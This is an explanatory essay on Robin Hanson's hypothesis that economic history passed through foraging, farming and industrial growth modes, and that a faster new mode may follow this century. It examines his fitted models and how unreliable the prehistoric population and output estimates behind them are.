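# Economic growth modes: past transitions and the hypothesis of a new one this century

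## What is a growth mode, and what is the claim about a new one?

A growth mode is a long period in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate that depends on one dominant way of producing. The usual count is three: foraging (hunting and gathering), farming and industry. World output doubled about every 230,000 years under foraging, about every 900 years under farming, and every 15 to 25 years under industry. A transition is the interval in which the economy passes from one mode to a faster one. There have been two, the agricultural revolution and the industrial revolution.

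Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extended this description into a hypothesis about the future in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He argued that the economy has twice moved to a growth rate something like a hundred times faster. If it can do so again, the next move could come within a century, and output might then double in weeks. No economy on record has grown nearly that fast, and the argument rests on only two earlier cases, one of them prehistoric.

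### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of everything the world economy produces in a year, or the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Our World in Data, in *Global GDP over the long run* (2025), defines GDP as the total value added in producing goods and services. Counting only the value added at each stage avoids counting a baker's flour again in the price of the bread. Since a dollar buys different amounts in different years and countries, economists convert the figures into international dollars, a hypothetical currency with the same purchasing power in every country and year. Our World in Data carries its series back to the year 1 by joining World Bank data from 1990 on, growth rates from the Maddison Project back to 1820, and older estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison before that. Estimates of output before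 the year 1 have to start from estimates of population.

The speed of growth can be expressed as a yearly percentage or as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For small rates this is about 70 divided by the rate in percent, so an economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. The same rule, used in reverse, converts the three doubling times into yearly rates.

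| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 70 years | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 0.02% | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% | 5.5% | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | about 25-fold | 60 times |

A forager or a medieval farmer could not have noticed growth of this kind within a lifetime; one bad harvest would have hidden it.

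Simple division reproduces all three doubling times. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson puts the population at about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and about 4 million people on the eve of farming. That 400-fold rise is between eight and nine doublings, each taking around 230,000 years. For the later modes, Hanson relies on the economic historian Brad De Long, whose *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) puts GWP at 0.51 billion international dollars in 5000 BC and 58.7 billion in 1500 AD, in 1990 prices. This is nearly seven doublings, or about one every 950 years. In the same series, GWP rises tenfold between 1950 and 2000, from about 4.1 trillion to 41 trillion, doubling about every 15 years.

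Fifteen years is a fairly short doubling time for the industrial mode. De Long's preferred series includes an extra fourfold rise in output per person since 1800 to account for goods that did not exist then, an adjustment De Long admits is somewhat arbitrary. Without it, the doubling time over the same half-century is closer to 18 years. Growth has also slowed since. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, GWP doubles every 20 to 23 years.

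The farming mode's "roughly constant" growth rate is an average over millennia that included periods of stagnation and collapse. In De Long's series, GWP was no higher in 400 AD than in the year 1, and it fell by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300.

### Constant growth and accelerating growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. If y is output and s the growth rate, then dy/dt = s·y, and the doubling time stays the same however large the economy becomes. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy, as in dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) with B above zero. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total, so output in the formula becomes infinite at a finite date.

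The next table compares two imaginary economies. Both start at size 1 and initially grow at 1% a year. In the hyperbolic economy, B equals 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever output does.

| Year | Exponential: size | Exponential: growth rate | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.1 | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 2.5 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
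| 99 | 2.7 | 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1% | infinite | infinite |

For half a century, an observer with poor data could hardly tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. No economy can become infinitely large, so a hyperbolic curve can describe growth only until the economy reaches some limit.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains that exponential growth does not require people to interact, because two separate populations that each grow at 1% still grow at 1% when counted together. Hyperbolic growth does require interaction. For example, people copy one another's inventions, so a larger population improves its methods faster. Hanson describes a series of exponential modes, whereas Roodman fits a single accelerating curve to the whole record, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions appearing only as small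 deviations from it.

### Why population can stand in for output before about 1800

For most of the past, there are estimates of population but almost none of output. Population can still serve as a measure of output because the world economy was Malthusian, meaning that extra output led to more people rather than to lasting gains in income per person. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism in 1798.

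Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, derive this from a small model. Workers farm a fixed amount of land, so each additional worker adds less output than the last. Income per worker is y = (AX/L)^α, where A is the level of technology, X the land, L the number of workers and α a number between 0 and 1. Adults spend a constant share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so the number of surviving children per adult is γy/ρ. Population stops changing when that number equals one, which happens at an income of ρ/γ. Better technology therefore leaves this income unchanged and raises the number of workers at which the economy settles, L = (γ/ρ)^(1/α)·AX.

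If better ploughs and seeds double A, income rises for a while and families raise more children. The land fills up, and income falls back to ρ/γ, with twice as many people at work and twice the total output. In the long run, output and population rise in the same proportion, so a population series has the same growth rate as the missing output series.

The evidence broadly fits. Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land went with denser populations but had no detectable effect on income per person. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint, with added text) cites studies of skeletons that put men's average height at about 63 inches in the preindustrial past, against 69 inches both before agriculture and today. Heights had no consistent trend between the invention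 of farming and the industrial age.

In De Long's figures, population rises 85-fold between 5000 BC and 1500 AD, from 5 million to 425 million, while output per person rises by only a third. These figures are not further support, because De Long worked out the early incomes from population growth, assuming that the Malthusian relation held. The small rise in output per person is therefore partly a result of that assumption.

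Population is no longer a good substitute for output once income per person starts growing quickly. From 1800 to 2000, population grew sevenfold and output per person more than eightfold, even without the allowance for new goods. Hanson (2000), a revision of the original paper, uses population as a guide only until about 1500, when output per person began to rise.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

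Hanson's hypothesis contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that economic growth has passed through a few distinct modes, each with its own steady rate. The second is that the economy grew roughly a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before it. The third is a forecast that another transition of similar size is possible within about a century.

Dividing economic history into modes implies that nearly all inventions, including writing and computers, did not change the world economy's growth rate. Some industry is always growing faster than the rest of the economy, but Hanson notes that such growth almost always slows once the industry is limited by the size of the whole economy. A new mode is the rare exception, a fast-growing way of producing that becomes so large that the whole economy grows at its rate.

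History could divide into growth modes even if the steps between them followed no regular pattern. The two known steps sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 60, which differ from each other by a factor of four. "Roughly a hundred" is a fair middle value, but two cases are weak evidence of a pattern. Hanson's statement that both steps exceeded a hundred depends on a fitted model in which industrial growth is still accelerating, towards a doubling time of about six years.

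On the other hand, a hundredfold step makes little sense unless the modes are real. Any accelerating curve produces large ratios if you cut it into eras and compare their average growth rates. The hyperbolic economy in the table above grows by an average of 1.4% a year over its first 50 years and 29% a year between years 90 and 99, without ever jumping. So the ratios alone cannot show that there were separate modes.

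The forecast could be wrong even if both claims about the past are right. Industry may be the fastest mode that physical limits allow, and Hanson makes the forecast conditional on faster modes being possible. The forecast also requires the next transition to resemble the earlier ones, both in how much growth speeds up and in how much output grows beforehand. Output grew a few hundredfold within each earlier mode and has already grown that much under industry, which is roughly the basis for "within a century". Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. The 2008 article gives a range of a week to a month, which fits better with a starting doubling time of six years than one of 15.

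The forecast could also come true even if past growth never came in distinct modes. Roodman's accelerating curve leads to far faster growth this century without a jump. Machines able to do most human work might also speed up the economy, whatever the pattern of growth over the last two million years.

### Where the idea came from

The idea began with charts of human population. In "The Human Population" (Scientific American, September 1960), the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted population over a million years on logarithmic scales. As Roodman describes it, the line climbs in successive waves for toolmaking, agriculture and industry. Steady exponential growth looks like a surge that levels off on such a chart, because the time axis stretches out the recent past. Hanson suspects that many who drew similar charts mistook exponential growth for a burst followed by stability.

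In 1998, De Long combined population figures with estimates of income per person to produce the first GWP series covering a million years. Hanson began a paper that September in which he replaced Deevey's rough prehistoric numbers in the series with newer ones from genetics, then fitted a sequence of exponential modes to the result. To his knowledge, no one had formally fitted such a sequence before.

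Hanson's confidence in the forecast shifted between versions of the paper. In the May 2000 version, Hanson calls a dramatic change within the next century likely, but the abstract of a later version has only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum brought the argument to a wider public and proposed machines that replace human labour as a cause. Hanson wrote there that it would be foolish to be confident that all the patterns will continue, and also foolish to ignore them.

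*AI can dramatically expand human agency* (Crawford 2025) makes a milder version of the claim, that a "fourth age" may follow the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, notes that yearly growth was below a hundredth of a percent in the stone age, a fraction of a percent under agriculture and in single digits under industry. If the pattern continues, the fourth age would eventually bring sustained double-digit growth. The economy would double in about seven years at 10% a year and in under three at 30%, and even 30% is only about ten times today's rate. Crawford considers AI the best candidate for the cause and expects it to take decades to transform most sectors, whereas agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. Crawford is also less committed to separate modes than Hanson, because he thinks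 growth looks smooth over thousands of years and shows steps only on a closer look.

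## How does the model of separate modes fit two million years of growth?

Hanson's evidence for separate modes is a pair of curves fitted to estimates of world output over two million years. His paper went through at least six versions between September 1998 and December 2000. The May 2000 version gives all the parameters of both fitted models.

### The data

Hanson's series has 54 points, and those from 10,000 BC onwards come from De Long. For earlier dates, Hanson replaced Deevey's three figures with two newer ones, about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The half-million estimate covers the whole span from one million to 500,000 BC, and Hanson placed it in the middle.

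These two points, together with De Long's 4 million people in 10,000 BC, determine the growth rate of the foraging mode. Population doubles 5.6 times over the first 1.25 million years, or once every 221,000 years. It then doubles three more times in 740,000 years, or once every 247,000. The two rates are close, so steady growth is a fair summary, but one point between the endpoints is little evidence. The genetic study that Hanson relies on concluded only that it could not reject exponential growth, which is weaker than showing that growth was exponential.

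Two points therefore cover more than 99% of the time span, whereas De Long's table has 18 entries for 1850 to 2000 alone. Any curve fitted to this series mostly reflects the last few thousand years.

Hanson measures output by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income, which puts prehistoric population and modern gross world product on one scale. Ten thousand foragers living at subsistence count as 10,000. World output in 2000 would have supported about 450 billion people at the 92 dollars a year that De Long assigns to the earliest foragers.

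The series also includes De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods. The table in De Long (1998) shows that the allowance begins in 1800 and adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth from then on. With the allowance, growth rises from 0.6% a year in 1750–1800 to 1.4% in 1800–1850, compared with 0.75% without it. Most of the apparent break at 1800 therefore comes from De Long's assumption about new goods.

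### Adding up four exponentials

The simplest formula for a sequence of modes is a sum of exponentials, one for each mode. Output at time t is then c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …, where each T is a mode's doubling time and each c is its size at a common starting date. Each mode grows at a constant rate. A slow mode that starts large dominates at first, and a fast one that starts tiny eventually overtakes it. The growth rate of total output is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output.

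Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Because the errors are in logarithms, a 20% miss counts the same in 5000 BC as in 2000 AD. The best four-term fit in the May 2000 version is as follows.

| Term | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term | Speed-up over the term before | Rise in output due to the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – | about 400-fold |
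| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 times | about 180-fold |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | about 9-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | at least 80-fold |

Hanson gives the model's average error as 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The 1.8% can hardly refer to output itself. In De Long's series, output grew by only 8% between 200 BC and 400 AD, while a term that doubles every 860 years grows by 62% over the same six centuries, so the curve must be off by a fifth or more somewhere in that period.

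The figure is more likely an error in the logarithm of output, which is what Hanson fitted. A 1.8% error in the logarithm of 200 million is an error of about 40% in the number itself. Read the same way, a 10% error means being off by a factor of nearly seven. The four exponentials still fit far better than this hyperbola, but they don't follow world output to within 2%. Hanson attributes most of the misses to swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which a sum of steadily growing terms cannot reproduce.

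The term that doubles every 58 years is hard to interpret, because it is the largest part of the economy from 1730 to 1903 but doesn't correspond to any obvious way of producing things. Hanson suspected that it only served to slow down the transition from farming to industry, and the arithmetic supports this. If the modes are simply added together, one that doubles every 15 years would go from 10% to 90% of a farming economy in about a century. The world growth rate rose for much longer than that, so the model needs an intermediate term to fit the data. With three terms instead of four, the fit was visibly much worse.

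Roodman notes that the model has every later revolution already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice. This is not so strange for the recent past. Run backwards, the farming term would support about 57,000 people in 10,000 BC, a reasonable number of early cultivators. But it shrinks to one person around 23,600 BC, and two million years ago it would support a fraction of a person with nearly 700 zeros after the decimal point.

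Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may make more attempts, so that someone finds the new mode sooner. Neither idea appears in the fitted equations, which describe how a new mode takes over once it exists.

### Letting the modes interact

To allow for both sudden and gradual transitions, Hanson replaced the plain sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which economists use to combine inputs:

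C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are what the old and new modes would each produce alone, and the power a sets how they combine. When a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is close to the larger of the two, so the economy switches almost at once. As a falls towards zero, the transition lengthens without limit. For three modes, Hanson applies the formula twice, first combining hunting with farming and then combining the result with industry.

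| Mode (May 2000 version) | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Rise in output due to the mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – | about 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | about 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | at least 590-fold | 0.094 |

The average error is 1.7%, and the total squared error is 8.5% lower than for the sum of four exponentials, which is a small improvement. The larger gain is that the model no longer needs the unnamed term, and every remaining mode has an interpretation. This is presumably part of why Hanson prefers it.

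The two powers determine how long each transition lasts. Total growth is again a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, but the weight on the new mode is now w = y^a/(x^a + y^a). The ratio of the new mode's weight to the old mode's, w/(1 − w), equals (y/x)^a and grows at a constant rate of a × the difference between the two growth rates. For w to go from 10% to 90%, this ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the change takes about 4.4/(a × the difference in growth rates) years.

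For farming, the growth rates differ by 0.076 percentage points a year. Multiplying this by 2.4 gives 0.00182, so the change takes 4.4 / 0.00182, or about 2,400 years, from roughly 6100 to 3650 BC. For industry, the difference is 10.9 percentage points. Multiplying this by 0.094 gives 0.0103, so the change takes about 430 years, from 1806 to 2234.

Hanson nevertheless calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth. Each transition has to be compared with the speed of the mode it leads to, even though the industrial one is shorter in calendar years. Farming took over within fewer than three of its own doubling times, whereas industry needs 68. Simply adding the modes together (a = 1) would give transitions of 5,800 years for farming and 40 for industry. The transitions that fit the data are less than half as long for farming and more than ten times as long for industry.

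The sharpness of the farming transition depends on a few data points between 10,000 and 2000 BC, and the model does not fit them especially well. In De Long's series, output grows by 16% from 10,000 to 8000 BC, while the fitted parameters give less than 1%. This error has little effect on a fit to the logarithm of output, even though the model's growth rate for the period is too low by a factor of about twenty.

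Hanson also seems to have moved away from this part of the result. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he treats the two transitions as similarly smooth, with growth picking up gradually from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed some 5,000 years ago. In the fitted model, by contrast, the growth rate reaches twice the foraging rate only around 7900 BC. The series has no points between 750,000 and 10,000 BC, so it cannot be used to tell which account is right.

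### What substitution and complementarity mean here

Suppose that hunting alone could feed 100 people in a valley, and so could farming alone. With a = 1, the two together feed 200. With a = 2.4, they feed only 133, because land and labour used for one are unavailable for the other. This is what Hanson means by farming substituting for hunting, and it makes sense that such a change goes quickly once farming has overtaken hunting.

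When a is below 1, two modes together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Hanson explains this by suggesting that better farming released workers for industry, while industrial technology improved farming. That is plausible, but the fitted value of a is extreme. At a = 0.094, two modes that could each support 100 people alone would together support about 160,000, which is hard to interpret as a measure of how much factories and farms help each other. The value has to be this small because nothing else in the formula can make the transition slow.

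The word "complement" can also mislead. Economists usually describe such relations by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Below one, each input remains essential. In the CES formula the elasticity is 1/(1 − a), so for industry it is about 1.1, slightly above one. By this standard, farming and industry are weak substitutes, and the economy could in principle run on either alone. Hanson uses the word more loosely, taking the plain sum as the dividing line. (For farming, the formula gives a negative elasticity, which lies outside the range that textbooks allow.)

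A gradual change in the world total may also have a simpler cause, which is that countries industrialised at different times, Britain long before Japan and Japan long before China. Many fairly quick national changes at different dates add up to a slow global one. A single power for the whole world cannot distinguish this from a slow change within each country.

### Why industry becomes dominant only in 2020

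The table's most surprising entry is the date for industry. Hanson announced a revised draft to a mailing list in March 2000, in a message titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. That draft gave the date as 2019, which the programmer Hal Finney took for a misprint. Finney (2000) asked whether agriculture could still be producing more than industry when farmers were only a tiny percentage of Americans. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years.

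Hanson replied that the economy was still in the middle of the transition, where the growth rate is only half its final value. The observed doubling time of about 15 years was therefore consistent with a final doubling time of 6.3 years. The fitted parameters give the following path.

| Year | Weight on industry | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.5% | 0.13% | 540 years |
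| 1700 | 4% | 0.5% | 150 years |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% | 62 years |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.6% | 27 years |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.1% | 14 years |
| 2020 | 50% | 5.7% | 12.5 years |
| 2100 | 69% | 8.0% | 9 years |

So 2020 is the year in which y overtakes x in the formula, and the weight on industry's growth rate passes one half. We can't directly infer from that date how much of world output comes from farms. In the May version, Hanson accepts that the labels can't be taken literally, since much of the non-farming economy would have to belong to the "old" mode.

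Hanson looked instead for something that was growing at the new speed before the whole economy was, and science is a candidate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. On this reading, the new mode spread knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas the old one spread seeds and tools from place to place. Hanson rightly calls the coincidence weak evidence, because different measures of science give doubling times from 10 to 20 years, and which one fits depends on which of the two models is used.

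In later writing, Hanson still treated the transition to industry as unfinished. Econlib (2004) quotes one such passage, which puts industry's final growth rate at 150 times that of farming.

### Testing the models on later growth

A flexible curve can fit the past and still predict badly, so Hanson refitted both models to only the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions for the twentieth century with what happened.

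| | Rise in world output, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|
| Growth continuing at its 1875–1900 rate | 14-fold |
| CES model | 22-fold |
| Sum of four exponentials | 35-fold |
| De Long's series | 37-fold |

The first row is a baseline that is not in Hanson's paper. Both models implied that growth would become faster than anything in the data up to 1900, and it did. The sum of four exponentials came within about 5% of the actual rise. The CES model fell well short, mainly because the refitted version had industry becoming dominant in about 2060 rather than 2020, but its estimate of industry's doubling time changed only from 6.3 years to 6.4. Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

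This is the best evidence in the paper, though it comes from a single cut-off year. Hanson also knew how the twentieth century had gone when choosing the form of the models. A forecaster in 1900 would have had no particular reason to add up four exponentials, one of them unnamed. The growth being predicted depends partly on an assumption, De Long's allowance for new goods. Without it, output rose about 19-fold over the century. This doesn't make the prediction a failure, because a model fitted to the unadjusted series would have made a different one.

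The years since 2000 test the model on data Hanson could not have had. With the May version's parameters, output grows 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019 in the CES model and about 2.4-fold in the sum of four exponentials. According to Roodman, GWP doubled over that period. Adding 0.7 percentage points a year for new goods, as De Long did, raises that to about 2.3-fold, which is fairly close to the sum of exponentials but clearly below the CES model. For 2026, the CES model gives growth of nearly 6%, while the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1%.

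The choice of model matters for the larger hypothesis because only the CES model gives speed-ups of well over a hundred at both steps. The sum of exponentials has the better record of prediction, but its speed-ups are 270, 15 and 4, which form no pattern. Even if the unnamed term is skipped, industry is only 57 times faster than farming. The CES model, however, requires industrial growth to keep accelerating, and it hasn't done so this century.

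### How many modes, and which ones?

Each exponential needs a starting size and a doubling time, so four of them use eight free parameters. Three exponentials and two powers also use eight, while a hyperbola uses at most three. The 54 data points constrain these parameters less than their number suggests, because output in 1960 is not independent of output in 1955 and the errors come in runs that last for centuries. Part of the gap between 1.8% and 10% reflects the extra flexibility. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the same De Long figures without the allowance for new goods and finds that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

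The number of modes also depends on the prehistoric data. In March 2000, Hanson was still using Deevey's figures, and the tables that Finney quotes from that draft have two modes before farming instead of one. In the CES model, their doubling times are 1.4 million and 130,000 years, so growth sped up only about tenfold. The later part of the fit is robust to the change of data, since the doubling times for farming and industry (908 and 6.3 years) and their powers (2.4 and 0.094) were almost the same as in May.

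Three weeks later, Hanson circulated a version with the new population figures, in which the two prehistoric modes had merged into one. It also added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains. Hanson took two trends from the fossil record since the Cambrian explosion, about 550 million years ago. The mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled every 50 million. Relative brain size is brain volume divided by the 2/3 power of body volume, so the largest brain grew by 1/50 + (2/3)/70 doublings per million years. That is one doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 since the Cambrian explosion.

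Foraging, with a doubling time of 224,000 years, is about 150 times faster than this. The CES model then has three speed-ups of roughly 150, 250 and 145 times instead of two, which makes the pattern look considerably stronger. But Hanson admits that brain volume and economic output are not directly comparable. He includes brain growth on the grounds that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. That makes brain growth a precondition for the economy, which isn't the same as an earlier stage of it.

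The choice of measure is also open. Relative brain size alone would give a speed-up of about 220 times, and body mass about 310 times. These estimates are all in the hundreds, which supports the claim of "over one hundred times" but not the close match with the step to industry. It seems safer to leave brains out and count two speed-ups.

The December 2000 version keeps both models. In the abstract, Hanson again describes each mode as multiplying output by a few hundred and growing a hundred times faster than the one before, consistent with the May tables. The visible change is that the forecast doubling time for the next mode is in days instead of weeks.

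In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to think that growth modes follow a particular pattern in their timing or speed, but he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. The model has no mechanism that would make one speed-up resemble the next. Hanson assumes that each new one is drawn from the same distribution.

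## How well do we know growth rates before modern statistics?

Nobody counted the world's population before modern censuses, which began in the late eighteenth century and spread during the nineteenth. Every earlier figure in Hanson's series is a reconstruction, and most of them derive from one popular book.

### One atlas behind most of the figures

The *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) is by Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) took its world population totals from the atlas for 10,000 BC onwards and from Deevey for earlier dates. De Long used Kremer's series, and Hanson used De Long's, replacing only the figures from before 10,000 BC.

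The usual alternative is Maddison's output series. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies De Long's and Maddison's series as the only long-run estimates of world growth that come close to best practice, but notes that Maddison draws heavily on the same atlas for everything before 1500. The two series therefore can't be used to check each other. The Maddison Project has continued the work, and its 2023 update covers 169 countries, according to Our World in Data, but new research on individual countries can only help where records exist.

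*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population estimates. They wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They found almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to calculate from in north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, yet their figures begin in 400 BC. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. In their estimates, over a third of all countries have the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000.

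McEvedy and Jones also chose figures to fit a curve. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it fit better with the exponential curve they believed everyone accepted. Figures chosen this way are poor evidence that population grew exponentially under farming. Kremer saw a different assumption in their atlas, that population rises after a great invention such as agriculture and then levels off until the next. If he was right, some of the steps in the data may come from the compilers' belief in economic revolutions.

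In their population atlas, McEvedy and Jones estimated many countries' populations from the kind of economy they thought each country had. Guinnane points out that using these estimates to measure economic success is therefore circular. This also weakens Ashraf and Galor's finding that better technology went with denser populations, because they used the atlas too. Ashraf and Galor split the atlas's regional totals among modern countries, so three-quarters of their countries in the Americas are not separate observations.

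The world population totals in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are often close to other demographers' totals, but this is limited evidence that they are accurate. McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones, and Guinnane concludes that this largely explains the agreement.

### The figures before 400 BC

The oldest part of the farming record is the weakest. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tried to trace Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to their source. As far as Garfinkel could tell, they all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's paper.

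The whole transition to farming falls within this period. In Kremer's table, population rises only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC, a doubling time of about 15,500 years. It then reaches 14 million by 3000 BC, a doubling time of about 1,350 years. The farming transition looks sharp in Hanson's model mostly because of this sudden change.

The estimated growth rate for the farming era also depends on the starting figure of 5 million. De Long mentions one outlier, Blaxter's estimate for around 5000 BC, which is about eight times as high as the others. If 40 million people were alive then, population would have doubled every 1,900 years until 1500, instead of every 1,000.

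Population estimates for the foraging era are no better. Deevey himself later called the prehistoric figures not very professional. Hanson instead used a genetic study by Hawks and colleagues, which puts the population at 1 million just before farming began. According to BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present*, that figure was calculated rather than measured, using an exponential growth equation that starts from an early bottleneck, when there were very few people.

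Hanson kept the atlas's estimate of 4 million people for 10,000 BC. If the figure were 1 million, population would have doubled once between 750,000 and 10,000 BC instead of three times, and growth in the second part of the foraging era would have been less than a third as fast as in the first. Growth in the foraging era therefore looks steady only because Hanson combined two sources whose estimates for 10,000 BC differ by a factor of four.

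### Turning population into output

De Long's output figures before 1820 contain little information beyond the population series. In the account that Equitable Growth reprinted, De Long compares world population growth with Maddison's income figures from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more GDP per person. De Long acknowledges that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air", and estimates earlier incomes by applying this relation to earlier population growth.

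An error in population therefore affects output twice, through the number of people and through their inferred income. If population grew by 0.04% a year instead of 0.08%, inferred income falls by about 47 dollars, which is about half the income De Long gives the earliest foragers. De Long also reports a series in which income stays constant before 1500. This avoids the double error, but constant income is just as much an assumption.

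### What a 1.5-fold error does

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the early data are very noisy. He noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to erase the apparent speed-up after that year, and that the real error could easily be larger. The following table keeps Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC (4 million) and 1500 (425 million) and changes only the figure for AD 1.

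| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (1.5 times lower) | 0.033% | 2,070 years | 0.088% | 790 years |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 1,850 years | 0.061% | 1,130 years |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042% | 1,670 years | 0.034% | 2,040 years |

Error in the population estimate for AD 1 hardly changes the growth rate before that date, because it is spread over 10,000 years, but it changes the rate afterward by almost half in either direction. Growth sped up by about two-thirds if the population in AD 1 was 170 million, but slowed down if it was 255 million.

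The higher figure is a real estimate, by the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben. A comparison by the U.S. Census Bureau lists estimates for AD 1 from 170 to 400 million, and the atlas is at the very bottom of that range. Biraben's own figures for the two dates give growth of 0.039% a year from AD 1 to 1500, and the United Nations' figures from 1999 give 0.034%. The acceleration after AD 1 looks like a peculiarity of the atlas. (Whether growth accelerated steadily over the whole of history is a separate dispute, which this one date can't settle.)

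### Counting people with radiocarbon

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without relying on the atlas. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal from a hearth or a piece of bone. More people leave more such remains. If twice as many dated remains come from one century as from another, there were probably about twice as many people, provided that the remains survived equally well and archaeologists looked equally hard.

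Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to foragers in what are now Wyoming and Colorado. They started with 7,986 dates and dropped 86 with measurement errors of more than 300 years. Each of the remaining 7,900 dates is a spread of possible years, so they added up the spreads to get a curve of relative population over time. They then raised the older part of the curve, because older remains have had longer to decay or wash away.

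From 13,000 to 6,000 years ago, the curve follows exponential growth of 0.041% a year, with an error of 0.003 points. Without the correction for lost remains, the rate is 0.053%. The population was within a factor of 1.25 of the trend about half the time and within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time. To test whether these swings were real, Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of dates from a population growing smoothly. Some of the spikes were side effects of converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years, but many other swings were too large to be chance.

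Zahid and colleagues compared this rate with published radiocarbon estimates for Europe over a period when Europeans were farming or taking up farming. The rates for Europe, Australia and North America as a whole all matched it within the margin of error, at about 0.04% a year. The researchers concluded that farming didn't raise the long-term growth rate, and that climate or human biology kept it near 0.04% almost everywhere for most of the last 12,000 years.

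They also cite HYDE, a series of world population estimates that gives growth of 0.043% a year, as a completely independent check. HYDE is independent of radiocarbon, but according to Guinnane it draws on McEvedy and Jones, so it adds less evidence than it seems to.

### What happens to the 250-fold jump

Growth of 0.04% a year means a doubling time of about 1,700 years. Hanson estimates a doubling time of 900 years for farmers, so if foragers were already growing at 0.04% a year, the growth rate less than doubled with the shift to farming. If early farmers also grew at 0.04%, the growth rate did not rise at all when farming began.

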